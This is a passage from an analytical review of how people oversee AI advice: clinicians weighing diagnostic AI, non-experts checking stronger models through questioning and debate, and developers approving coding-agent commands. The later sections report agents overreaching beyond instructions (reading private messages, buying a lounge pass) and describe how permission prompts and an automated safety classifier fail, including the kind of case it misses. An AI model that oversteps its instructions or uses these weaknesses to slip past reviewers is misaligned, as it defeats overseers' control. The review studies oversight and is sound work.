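Physicians may also have improved by trusting the coloured light, rather than by becoming more critical of machines. The light is a machine's output too, and a physician who accepted it without question would score well whenever it was right. The design doesn't separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure, which gives no information about the particular case.

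Testing with inserted errors probably also makes the warning light look more reliable than it would be with a model's own errors. A person had altered ChatGPT's recommendations, so other models had a good chance of detecting the errors. When a model makes its own mistake, other models may make the same one and rate the answer highly. The physician would then see a green light on a wrong answer.

### The effort of correcting an AI

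Accepting advice is often less work than rejecting it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this difference with 2,784 online participants. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a suggested value for the company's greenhouse gas emissions, and marked the value as correct or incorrect. The suggestions were presented as "according to the AI", but the researchers had prepared them. Half of the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect.

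The required extra work made people reject fewer suggestions. They missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct values, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%). A regression with further controls showed no difference in accuracy. The extra work therefore seems to have made people more likely to accept suggestions, without making them worse at distinguishing correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

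The score covers seven tables, four with a wrong suggestion and three with a correct one. If the requirement made people miss 3 more of every 100 wrong suggestions, they must have wrongly rejected about 9 fewer of every 100 correct ones for accuracy to rise by 2 points. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Missing a tumour is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, so a hospital might want the opposite shift even if it lowered overall accuracy.

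Attitudes to AI also predicted performance. About a week before the task, some participants had answered a survey on AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate, while sceptics rejected more suggestions, both correct and wrong. Beck and colleagues conclude that sceptics detect errors more reliably.

However, the mix of suggestions favoured sceptics. Someone who rejected every suggestion would have scored 57%, and someone who accepted every one would have scored 43%. If the system had been right 95% of the time, the same readiness to reject suggestions could easily have lowered accuracy. The researchers also could not assign attitudes at random, so another trait of sceptics, such as greater care with details, may explain part of the difference.

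Two other changes had little effect. A bonus for the most accurate 10% did not improve performance, and it made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. Participants did not find out the correct values, so early errors could lower their trust only if they noticed the errors themselves.

The kind of error mattered much more. People caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke one of the accounting rules. The rules were on everyone's screen, but applying them took some understanding. Only 21% of people accepted one correct suggestion that looked wrong to those who did not know a particular distinction in emissions accounting. People may therefore accept many wrong suggestions because they do not understand the evidence, which calls for a different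 remedy than trusting the machine too much does.

### Too little weight on good advice

Trials with planted errors can detect too much reliance on AI but not too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) could detect both because it used real predictions from an AI system that reads chest X-rays. In the study, 227 radiologists estimated the probability of abnormalities, with or without the AI's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. The combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists served as the correct answer.

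The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Seeing its predictions reduced the average distance between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but did not make their estimates more accurate on average. The clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues describe the radiologists' judgements with Grether's rule, using b for the weight on the AI's prediction and d for the weight on the radiologist's own evidence. They call it automation bias when b is larger than d, meaning the radiologist gives the AI's prediction too much weight relative to their own evidence, and automation neglect when b is smaller than d. This definition concerns the weight a person gives to advice in general, whereas Qazi and colleagues measured the damage done by wrong advice. A physician who gives a good system exactly the right weight shows no automation bias under this definition,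 but will still follow some of its wrong advice.

The radiologists showed automation neglect, and *Learning from an Unknown DGP* reports the same pattern in its participants. But neglect alone can't explain why the predictions failed to help. Someone who only underweights good evidence still adjusts their judgement in the right direction, though too little, which is better than not adjusting it at all.

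The missing piece is that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen, when both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose a shadow on the image leads a radiologist to odds of 4 to 1 that a disease is present. Taken alone, the AI's prediction also favours disease by 4 to 1, but mostly because of the same shadow, so it should raise the odds only by a factor of 1.5:

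- The correct odds are 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1, or 86%.
- Treating the two readings as independent gives 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94%.
- Treating them as independent and giving the AI half its weight (b = 0.5) gives 4 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89%.

The last radiologist gives the AI's prediction too little weight and still overreacts to it. In the experiment, confident predictions that a disease was absent improved radiologists' judgements, while uncertain predictions made them worse. With the AI's predictions, judgements improved among radiologists who had been uncertain and worsened among those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

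Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. This conclusion depends on accepting the five experts' opinion as the standard, although standards constructed in other ways gave similar results. Agarwal and colleagues do not establish whether radiologists update their beliefs incorrectly or misunderstand how the AI works. Open distrust is an unlikely explanation, because the radiologists had seen fifty examples of the AI's output and only 16% thought it inaccurate.

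The form of the advice may partly explain the difference from the Pakistani trials. A bare probability is easy to ignore, whereas a written diagnosis gives reasons that a physician can adopt. The same people can also trust AI too much or too little. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the X-ray study, told Radiology Today that radiologists sometimes defer too much to AI and sometimes discount its valid findings.

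### Judgements before and after the advice

Asking physicians for a probability before and after the advice shows how much the advice changed their judgement, which their final answer alone does not. If the adviser's accuracy is known, Bayes' rule gives the correct change.

Suppose an AI reports a blood clot in 80% of patients who have one and in 20% of patients who don't. When it reports a clot, the odds of one are multiplied by 4, provided that the report adds to what the physician already knows. Three physicians examine similar patients, read that the AI has found a clot, and all conclude that the probability of a clot is 63%.

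| Probability before | Correct probability after | Physician's probability after | Update slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63% | 63% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 31% | 63% | 2.0 |
| 55% | 83% | 63% | 0.2 |

If none of the patients has a clot, a trial that scored only final answers would count all three physicians as equally misled. But the physician who started at 30% used the advice reasonably, though it happened to be wrong. The one who started at 10% moved twice as far as the advice justified, and the one who started at 55% gave it too little weight.

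The physician who started at 10% could have moved too far either because they anchored on the AI's answer or because they overestimated the AI's accuracy. Telling physicians how accurate the AI is would make the second explanation less likely. The experimenter could also show some physicians a diagnosis and tell them that a computer picked it at random, as in tests of anchoring in language models. Any consistent movement towards that diagnosis would be anchoring.

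Counting changed answers is simpler but less informative. In a study cited by *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for a computer's wrong advice in 6% of cases. The physician who went from 30% to 63% would count towards such a figure without having made a reasoning error. The figure should also be compared with the number of cases in which advice turned a wrong decision into a correct one.

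Asking people why they changed their minds can help show whether they used advice well, though their accounts of their own reasons may be inaccurate. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed their classification, they cited an overlooked finding and greater trust in the AI about equally often. When only their confidence changed, they mainly cited trust in the AI. Looking again at an overlooked finding is a sound use of advice even if the AI turns out to be wrong.

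Asking physicians for an initial answer can affect their final one. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, had 50 physicians answer questions about a patient with chest pain and then reconsider after reading GPT-4's advice. In a design like this, physicians may stick to their first answers, which makes the advice look less influential. They may also improve because they look at the case twice. Researchers could measure the effect of the second look by having another group reconsider without advice.

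Agarwal and colleagues reduced both problems by having 33 radiologists read the same 60 cases with and without the AI in separate sessions at least two weeks apart. The radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. Their unaided readings were therefore a fair measure of what they would have thought without the AI. Experimenters could use the same method with a language model's written advice if they included the model's natural mistakes as well as planted ones.

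## Non-experts checking a stronger model's answers

People often ask language models about subjects they know little about, so they can't check the answers against their own knowledge as a physician can with medical advice. Someone without legal training, for example, may ask whether a contract is valid and have to decide whether to believe a fluent answer. Scalable oversight is researchers' term for the general problem of supervising a system with more knowledge than its supervisors.

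Experiments on this problem need a benchmark answer, so someone has to know more than the participants. Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, which uses tasks that a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts work with the model without help from the experts, whose answers are used only to score the result.

### Why accepting every answer is hard to beat

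Suppose a model is right on 75% of a set of questions with two options each. An overseer who knows nothing about the subject can get 75% too, by accepting every answer. If the overseer checks the answers instead, their accuracy is

accuracy = a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × c

where a is the model's accuracy, f is the share of its correct answers that the overseer wrongly rejects, and c is the share of its wrong answers that the overseer corrects. Checking beats always accepting only if

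c / f > a / (1 − a)

If a model is right 75% of the time, the overseer must be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a correct one. If the model is right 95% of the time, the overseer must be more than 19 times as likely to do so.

Deferring to a good model is therefore sensible on average, and it gets harder to beat as models improve. But an overseer who always defers never catches a mistake. That is a problem if the mistakes do serious harm, or if developers train the model on people's verdicts, because approving a wrong answer then rewards the model for giving it.

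### Conversations with a model that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether people could do better than always deferring. In their first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions with two options, one each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. GPT-3.5 had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers put them to it directly. (An overview in the paper mentions GPT-4, but the methods section and appendix give GPT-3.5.)

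Participants knew the model was usually but not always right. They gave a probability for each option, questioned the model as they liked and then gave new probabilities. Half first read arguments that GPT-3.5 had written for both options, because earlier research had found that considering the opposite view can reduce confirmation bias.

The conversations raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, still significantly below the 75% they would have got by accepting the model's direct answer every time. On the 192 questions the model got wrong, participants gave 72 correct answers, or 38%. Their overall score implies that they were right on about 82% of the questions the model got right. They rejected wrong answers about twice as often as correct ones, but needed to do so three times as often to match the 75%. Compared with always accepting the model's answer, correcting its errors raised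 their accuracy by about 9 percentage points, and rejecting its correct answers lowered it by about 13.

But these participants would have done better than someone who always accepted the model's answer if accepting a wrong answer was more than about 1.4 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one.

Some of the 72 corrections involved no checking. In 20 cases, GPT-3.5 supported the correct option during the conversation, so participants could be right just by agreeing. In 12 others, the participant learned nothing useful, seemed to have entered the opposite of what they meant, already knew the answer or looked it up. In the remaining 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer from its responses. Looking for contradictions will probably work less well on newer models, because a model can be consistently wrong.

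Participants also tended to move towards the model's direct answer when it was wrong. On average, they multiplied their odds on that answer by 4.5 when it was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong. A participant who started at 50% would therefore end at 82% if the answer was right and 69% if it was wrong.

Reading arguments for both options did not significantly change overall accuracy, which was 73% with the arguments and 69% without. However, participants who had read the arguments were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. If the arguments had no effect on the other questions, the overall difference of 4 points corresponds to about 16 points on the ones the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned to compare accuracy on those questions separately, so the result needs replication.

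The arguments may have helped people recognise errors, or they may only have made people trust the model less. Participants who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer, and this reduction did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Lower trust can raise accuracy on questions the model gets wrong without lowering it on the others, because a participant is counted as right whenever they give the correct answer more than 50%. Someone who gives it 70% instead of 90% is still right by this measure. A Brier score does penalise that loss of confidence, and it was worse for the group that read the arguments (0.376 against 0.329, where lower is better). Even if this remedy helps people catch mistakes, it also makes them less confident in correct answers, which is a drawback when the model is mostly right.

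### Online research after reading the answer

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues let participants search the web, because people who can only question the model have no independent source to check it against. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second probability. They then spent about 20 minutes on research, without using AI, and gave a third. The instructions described the answers as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48.

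About half of the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 had suggested for checking each answer, such as what a particular Lojban word means. This guidance did not help:

| | With guidance | Without guidance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 73% | 74% | 0.19 |
| Movement towards the correct answer (log-odds) | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.09 |

The scores varied so little that the guidance is unlikely to have raised accuracy by more than a point or two. In a second planned analysis, the guidance slightly reduced movement towards the correct answer. This reduction appeared only in the first wave of participants. Those in the second wave earned a $15 bonus for most correct answers and had somewhat different instructions.

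GPT-4's suggestions may have been the problem. For the 12 questions the model got wrong, experts judged that only 28 of its 72 suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

Both groups scored close to the 75% they would have got by accepting every answer. Ten other people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers and averaged 73%, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them did better than all 106 participants in the main study. This group was too small to establish whether seeing the answers helped, and its members were not randomly assigned. Scores varied much less among people who saw GPT-4's answers, which suggests that these people often reached the same conclusions, as they would if they mostly followed the model.

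More worryingly, doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones, with or without guidance. The bonus did not prevent this.

Anyone can have bad luck and find evidence for a wrong answer. But for a person who weighs evidence correctly, research should on average lower confidence in wrong answers. Suppose that research turns up a serious problem with 60% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. Someone who starts at 75% should drop to 33% after finding a problem and rise to 87% after finding none. Their average confidence in wrong answers should then be

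0.6 × 33% + 0.4 × 87% ≈ 55%

Participants moved in the opposite direction, so they must have misjudged what they found. Recchia and colleagues suggest that this was due to confirmation bias. A wrong legal answer can cite a real rule and describe the facts accurately before drawing the wrong conclusion. People who believe the conclusion may become more confident each time they verify one of these claims, even though most of the claims would be true whether or not the conclusion was right.

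Misleading web pages could also explain the result. GPT-4 learned from text on the web, so the questions it gets wrong may be ones on which web pages mislead people too. An experimenter could test this by randomly assigning some people to do their research before they see the model's answer. If those people moved towards the same wrong answers, belief in the model could not be the cause. The sample is also small, with only twelve wrong answers.

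Hiding the answer would not always remove the bias, because overseers may guess what the model would say. For example, someone checking whether a model is safe can expect it to say that it is safe.

### How a person and a model can win without any checking

An earlier experiment, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), gave more encouraging results. People answered multiple-choice questions with and without an AI assistant. Some questions came from MMLU, which is based largely on practice exams. Others came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes for each question. The model's accuracy depended on how the researchers prompted it.

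| | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57% | 57% to 66% | 75% |
| QuALITY | 49% | 59% to 67% | 77% |

On both tasks, people with the assistant did better than people alone or the model alone, but only four people per task were counted. Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth person from each group, who had scored 84% or 89% without the assistant, because sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model. They acknowledge that this makes it harder to see cases where the assistant does not help.

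Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with a wrong one. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. One might expect the opposite if people became accurate by questioning the model. The researchers suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

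A made-up example with 100 four-option questions shows how well that rule can work. The person knows 40 of the answers and guesses the rest, while the model is right 60% of the time both on the questions the person knows and on the ones they guess.

| | Person alone | Model alone | Person answers if they know, otherwise defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 questions the person knows | 40 | 24 | 40 |
| 60 questions the person does not know | 15 | 36 | 36 |
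| Total correct | 55 | 60 | 76 |

The person beats the model by 16 points without checking any of its answers. The real MMLU figures fit this rule well. A person who scores 57% by knowing or guessing knows about 43% of the answers. If they defer on the rest to a model that is right 57% of the time on those questions, they score about 75% overall, the same as the observed score.

The advantage comes entirely from questions that the person can answer and the model cannot. If the model in the example could also answer the 40 questions that the person can, it would score 76 on its own and the rule would add nothing. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, participants began at 55% on questions with two options, so they knew only about 10% of the answers. The rule would have raised their score to about 78%, barely above the model's 75%.

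The reanalysis does not prove that people followed this rule. Difficult questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the correlation does not show that long conversations did harm. People who deferred to the model would also have had little reason to send four or five messages. Those who sent that many may have tried to check the model's answers and gained little from it.

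The rule explains the QuALITY result less well. By the same calculation, people who deferred to the model's plain answers would score about 72%, but the participants scored 77%. The length of the conversation made no difference to accuracy. Participants reported asking the assistant for quotations and then searching the story for them. Checking answers this way requires no expertise because the evidence is in the story. With four participants, a gap of 5 points is weak evidence that the checking helped.

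### Debate and criticism with newer models

The models in these studies are old. Newer ones would probably be right more often, which would make it harder for people to do better than they would by always accepting the model's answer. Paid participants may also check less carefully than people who are responsible for the outcome. Questions with two options make correction easy, since rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one. Someone who rejects a wrong answer to an open question still has to find a better one.

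Two experiments from 2026 used newer models and debate, a more developed version of arguments for both sides. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. The theory is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. Participants first chose between two statements about a technology, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them. One group then read a debate with three short arguments from each side and chose again. Another group had a single adviser that argued for one of the statements.

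Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% in the debate group and went from 51% to 49% in the group with a single adviser. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people but a single adviser does not. But the adviser made people more confident, much as online research did in Recchia and colleagues' second study.

The evidence for debate is weaker than these figures suggest. Each group had fewer than 100 people, so the 9-point difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started below 50%, so its score would have risen by about 9 points even if everyone had guessed at random the second time. Other participants read a debate and then discussed it in a group. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after they read the debate, which makes a real benefit more plausible, although the increase was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

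The comparison also provides little evidence about a model that is usually right. The researchers assigned the adviser to argue for the false statement half of the time, so people who always accepted its advice would have scored 50%. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Flash to choose between the statements without a debate, it was right 93% of the time. People who copied its answers would have done far better than people who read a debate. Debate could still be useful if there were reason to think a model was giving false answers on purpose, because deferring to the model offers no protection against that.

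*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a more realistic baseline, in which the stronger model argues for its own answer. The judges were weaker models, not people. In the debate condition, a second copy of the stronger model could agree with the answer or criticise it. The tasks were coding and logic problems whose answers a program could verify.

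The critic helped in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In those three, judges accepted 7 to 10 fewer of every 100 wrong answers and rejected correct ones about as often as before. The effect on overall accuracy is smaller because most answers were correct. One of the stronger models, Qwen3.5-122B, solved 74% of the coding problems, so a reduction of this size would raise its judge's accuracy by only 2 or 3 percentage points. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

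In the two pairings without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The judges also verified answers much less often after reading the critic's opinion, and treated the opinion as testimony instead of a claim to check. Because they had only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation for the missing benefit as a hypothesis.

Critics might help people as well. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which model-written criticism helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Invented problems do more harm as models improve. If a model is right 95% of the time and a critic leads people to reject 5% of its correct answers, they have to correct 95% of its wrong ones to be as accurate as someone who always accepts the model's answers.

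## Developers approving the actions of coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that writes software and acts on a computer by running commands, editing files and fetching data. It usually asks the developer for permission before taking an action that could do harm, which can happen dozens or hundreds of times a day. A harmful command can delete files as soon as the developer approves it, but nearly all the commands are safe, so approving is nearly always the right decision.

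Much of the data on these decisions comes from Anthropic, which develops and sells the coding agent Claude Code. The company published the data while introducing auto mode, a feature that replaces most permission prompts with an automated classifier, so it has a commercial interest in finding that people review commands badly.

### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic infers from the later figure that many users approve reflexively. That may be true, but an approval rate cannot establish it, because the rate depends mainly on how many commands were safe. If 10 of 1,000 commands are dangerous, a user who checks every command and rejects only those 10 still approves 99%.

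| Reviewer | Safe commands refused | Dangerous commands let through | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, refuses no safe ones | 0 | 8.6 | 99.9% |
| Catches every dangerous command, refuses 20 safe ones | 20 | 0 | 97.0% |
| Refuses 30 commands at random | 29.7 | 9.7 | 97.0% |

Someone who refuses commands at random can have the same approval rate as someone who catches every dangerous one. The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% may mean that users became less careful, or that newer models proposed fewer commands worth refusing.

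Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. But a developer can reject a safe plan because they prefer another way of doing the work, so people who reviewed plans and commands equally carefully would still reject plans more often than commands.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory distinguishes two reasons why a reviewer might approve a dangerous command. They may be unable to tell it from a safe one, which is a lack of sensitivity, or they may notice something suspicious but want more evidence before refusing, which is a matter of their criterion. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies measures of sensitivity and criterion to language models that oversee other models.

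In the standard version of the theory, each command gives the reviewer an impression of how dangerous it is. These impressions vary with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0 for safe commands and d′ for dangerous ones. The reviewer refuses whenever the impression exceeds their criterion. The distance d′ measures sensitivity, and an experimenter can calculate it from the shares of dangerous and safe commands that the reviewer refuses:

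d′ = z(share of dangerous refused) − z(share of safe refused)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve, so z is 1 for 84%, 0 for 50% and −1 for 16%. A reviewer who refuses 84% of dangerous commands and 16% of safe ones has a d′ of 2. A reviewer who refuses 50% of dangerous commands and about 2% of safe ones also has a d′ of 2. The two are equally good at telling dangerous commands from safe ones, but the second needs more evidence before refusing.

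In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Their instructions required 11 of the actions. The other seven went beyond the instructions, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. The 34 participants who decided on every action themselves blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, they would have blocked 82% of the overreaching actions, but also 18% of the required ones.

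Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted any action the task had not called for as overreach, including a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Many travellers would welcome that call, and 30 of the 34 participants allowed it. Excluding that call, participants blocked 68% of the overreaching actions.

### One dangerous command in a session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to study how people review the actions of coding agents. The testers used Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

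Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic describes the commands as "clearly dangerous" but does not define the term or list the commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was. The testers also had less at stake than developers working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual.

The largest gap in the results is that Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused safe commands. Without that figure, a catch rate of 13.6% is compatible with very different levels of sensitivity:

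| Share of safe commands refused | d′ if people catch 13.6% of dangerous ones |
|---|---|
| 13.6% | 0 |
| 3% | 0.8 |
| 0.1% | 2.0 |

If testers also refused 13.6% of safe commands, they could not tell safe commands from dangerous ones. If they refused only one safe command in 1,000, they were slightly better at telling them apart than Yan's participants, and missed most of the dangerous ones because they were so reluctant to refuse. The middle row uses 3%, the refusal rate of Claude Code's users, who may behave differently from the testers.

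### Why people miss rare dangers

Developers' reluctance to refuse actions is to be expected when dangerous actions are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searched cluttered images for targets, much as baggage screeners do, and missed a larger share of the targets when few images contained one. Later research attributed this low-prevalence effect largely to a shift in criterion, meaning that people who seldom find a target demand more evidence before they report one.

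Some of this shift is reasonable. If only 1% of commands are dangerous, a slightly suspicious command is still probably safe. The table shows the best criterion for a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who sees 1,000 commands, 10 of them dangerous. The best criterion depends on how bad the reviewer considers each kind of mistake.

| A missed danger is | Dangerous commands caught (of 10) | Safe commands refused (of 990) | Approval rate |
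|---|---|---|---|
| as bad as a needless refusal | 1.0 | 0.5 | 99.9% |
| 10 times as bad | 4.4 | 16 | 98% |
| 99 times as bad | 8.4 | 157 | 83% |

A reviewer who only wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would catch about 10% of dangerous commands, fewer than the testers did, so a low catch rate need not mean that people are inattentive or ignorant. But making the fewest mistakes is a poor goal if one command can destroy a company's database. To catch 8 of the 10 dangerous commands, the same reviewer would have to be stricter and refuse about 120 safe ones.

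Yan's participants caught a much larger share of overreaching actions than Anthropic's testers did of dangerous commands. Overreach made up 39% of the actions Yan's participants saw, whereas Anthropic's testers each saw only one dangerous command. The result fits the low-prevalence effect, but the experiments also differed in the people, the tasks and the wording of the prompts.

### Fatigue, haste and lack of knowledge

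Anthropic calls the loss of attention over many prompts "approval fatigue". In the trial, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the decline, but so could learning. If a tester initially believes that 1 command in 10 is dangerous, and gives this belief the weight of 10 observations, Bayes' rule lowers the estimate to 1 in 60 after 50 safe commands. The tester would then need stronger evidence of danger to refuse a command. Haste could also explain the decline, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

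The published data are not enough to tell whether testers approved dangerous commands because they had raised their criterion for refusing, had stopped reading some of the prompts, or didn't know the commands were dangerous. If testers had only raised their criterion, they would also have refused fewer safe commands as the session went on, and d′, which measures how well they distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones, would have stayed the same. If they had stopped reading some of the prompts, d′ would have fallen. Giving testers a break could also help distinguish these two explanations, because it should restore attention without changing their estimates of how common dangerous commands are. If testers still approved the same commands in an unhurried quiz, that would suggest a lack of knowledge.

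Developers' accounts suggest that several of these causes operate together. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they had become less careful over time and 21% approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Developers who do this may approve most prompts quickly and still catch the dangerous ones.

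Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code do not seem to be more careful than others when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven types of agent action, such as running privileged commands and reading sensitive files. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. These percentages include developers who often approved only one type of action, such as internet access, without close review and scrutinised all the others.

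In the same survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This gives little support to the idea that people approve too much because they are unaware of the risks. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear about more problems and also face more prompts. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and developers may overstate how careful they are.

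Even an attentive developer can lack the information needed for a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Incident reports leave out sessions where nothing went wrong, so these counts do not show how risky automatic approval or uninformative prompts are.

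The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) checked an agent's finished work by running tests and inspecting its output. These checks did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, so more checking of the same kind would not have helped. Participants were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied substantially.

### Fewer prompts

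The most direct remedy for fatigue is for the agent to ask for approval less often. Developers already arrange this by telling it to stop asking about certain commands. Such a rule reduces the number of decisions but does not make developers better at them, and any dangerous command it covers runs without review.

Yan tested whether rules could also improve protection. One group of participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories of action, such as spending money and deleting things. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked about 20 percentage points fewer overreaching actions than people who decided on every action. They personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, so the rules were not directly responsible for most of them. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, and then said yes more often when the assistant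 asked. Yan did not assign everyone to the groups at random, because a later round of recruitment filled only the group with rules.

A third group in the same experiment saw only the 10 actions an automated reviewer had passed on, including all seven that were overreach. Fatigue and the low-prevalence effect would both predict a higher catch rate in this group, because it saw fewer prompts and 70% of them were overreach. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the 59.6% blocked by participants who saw all 18 actions. But 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and overreach was common in both groups, so the result provides little evidence about long sessions in which dangerous actions are rare.

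### Seeded test cases

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them. This measures the catch rate directly, which an approval rate cannot do. Anthropic measured a large group's catch rate by planting one command per person, but one command is too few to estimate an individual's rate. Even a developer who catches 10 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate between about 30% and 70%.

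Seeded cases also make dangerous commands more common, which should lower the criterion. Adding 50 of them to the 1,000 commands in the earlier example raises the dangerous share from 1% to 5.7%. With sensitivity still at 2, the reviewer who wants as few mistakes as possible would then catch about 34% of dangerous commands instead of 10%, and refuse about 8 safe ones instead of fewer than 1. The planted commands would have to resemble real ones, or developers could learn to spot the tests and still miss the real dangers.

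Telling reviewers how they did on seeded cases might also make the work more tolerable. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations for three months. The tutors disliked the repetition and never learned whether their corrections made any difference. Developers can see that a command they refused didn't run, but they rarely find out whether it would have done harm.

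### Automated screening

An automated checker does not tire, but like a human reviewer it has a sensitivity and a criterion. Anthropic's classifier has a fast first stage that flags anything suspicious and a second stage that reasons about the flagged actions before deciding whether to block them. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones, while the two stages together blocked 0.4% and missed 17%. Adding the second stage mostly shifted the criterion, although it also raised sensitivity (d′) from about 2.9 to 3.6.

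The 17% estimate comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In each case, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out dangers that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user.

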